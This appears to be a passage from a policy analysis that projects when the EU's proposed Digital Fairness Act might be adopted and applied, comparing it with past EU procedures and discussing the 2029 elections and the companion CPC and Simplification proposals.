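| Digital Services Act | 15 December 2020 | 19 October 2022 | 22 months | September 2028 | October 2029 |
| UCPD | 18 June 2003 | 11 May 2005 | 23 months | October 2028 | November 2029 |
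| AI Act | 21 April 2021 | 13 June 2024 | 38 months | January 2030 | February 2031 |

The Digital Services Act is probably the closest precedent, because it was also a regulation with disputed rules on interface design and new powers for the Commission. If the Digital Fairness Act moved at the same pace, the Council would agree its general approach in October 2027, during Greece's presidency, and Parliament would adopt its position that December. Negotiators would reach a deal in March 2028, during Italy's presidency, and lawyers and translators would then finish the text before the signing in September, during Latvia's.

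The AI Act took much longer, partly because general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT became widely used during the negotiations and legislators had to write rules for them. The DFA's rules on AI shopping agents could cause similar delays because these products are changing quickly. Most of the DFA, however, concerns practices legislators already know well.

On this evidence, the act will most likely be adopted in the second half of 2028 and apply from autumn 2029. The law firm Goodwin's 2025 suggestion that it could enter into force by late 2027 now looks too optimistic, because that would require a faster procedure than any in the table.

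#### The 2029 elections

Voters will elect a new Parliament in June 2029, and the outgoing one will probably hold its last votes in April. That leaves about 29 months from the proposal to pass it, six more than the UCPD took.

Elections can also speed up a law. Parliament voted on the UCPD in April 2004, on the Modernisation Directive in April 2019 and on the AI Act in March 2024, each time less than three months before an election. The UCPD then needed a second reading in the new Parliament, and the Modernisation Directive was not formally adopted until November. If the DFA followed the Modernisation Directive's example, Parliament would vote in April 2029 and the law would apply around the end of 2030.

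Under Parliament's rules, a file lapses if it has not reached a plenary vote before an election, though the new Parliament can decide to take it up again. The new MEPs could then choose a different rapporteur and reopen settled points. The next Commission, due to take office in late 2029, could also withdraw the proposal.

#### The 12-month deadline

Negotiators could also move the date by changing Article 40. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog calls the 12-month period short, and businesses will probably ask for more time. If the period were 24 months, a DFA adopted at the UCPD's pace would apply in November 2030. Consumers would get the new protections a year later, but the UCPD's existing bans would remain in force until then.

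### If one of the three proposals falls behind

The DFA, the new CPC Regulation and the Simplification Directive each follow a separate procedure, so Parliament and the Council could adopt them at different times or reject only one.

If the new CPC rules applied later than the DFA, traders would have to comply with the DFA, but the Commission could not yet investigate or fine them. National authorities would enforce the DFA under the 2017 cooperation system. This would work at first, though it would postpone the main benefit of choosing a regulation. The DFA would need a sentence delaying Article 30(4), which gives the Commission these powers, until the new CPC rules apply.

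If the DFA were delayed instead, the Commission could begin with other directly applicable laws, such as those on air passengers' rights. National law would still govern false stock notices until the DFA applied.

The Simplification Directive would probably take effect last even if the legislators adopted all three texts on the same day, because national parliaments would have to transpose it. Until they did, a lender that sells loans through an app might have to follow both the DFA's ban on manipulative interfaces and the older national rules on the same subject. The two sets of rules are similar enough to comply with both, but the overlap would delay the promised simplification.

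A fourth relevant file is the KIDS Act, proposed in September. Without it, game studios might have to switch off virtual currencies for minors before the EU has agreed when and how a service must check a player's age.
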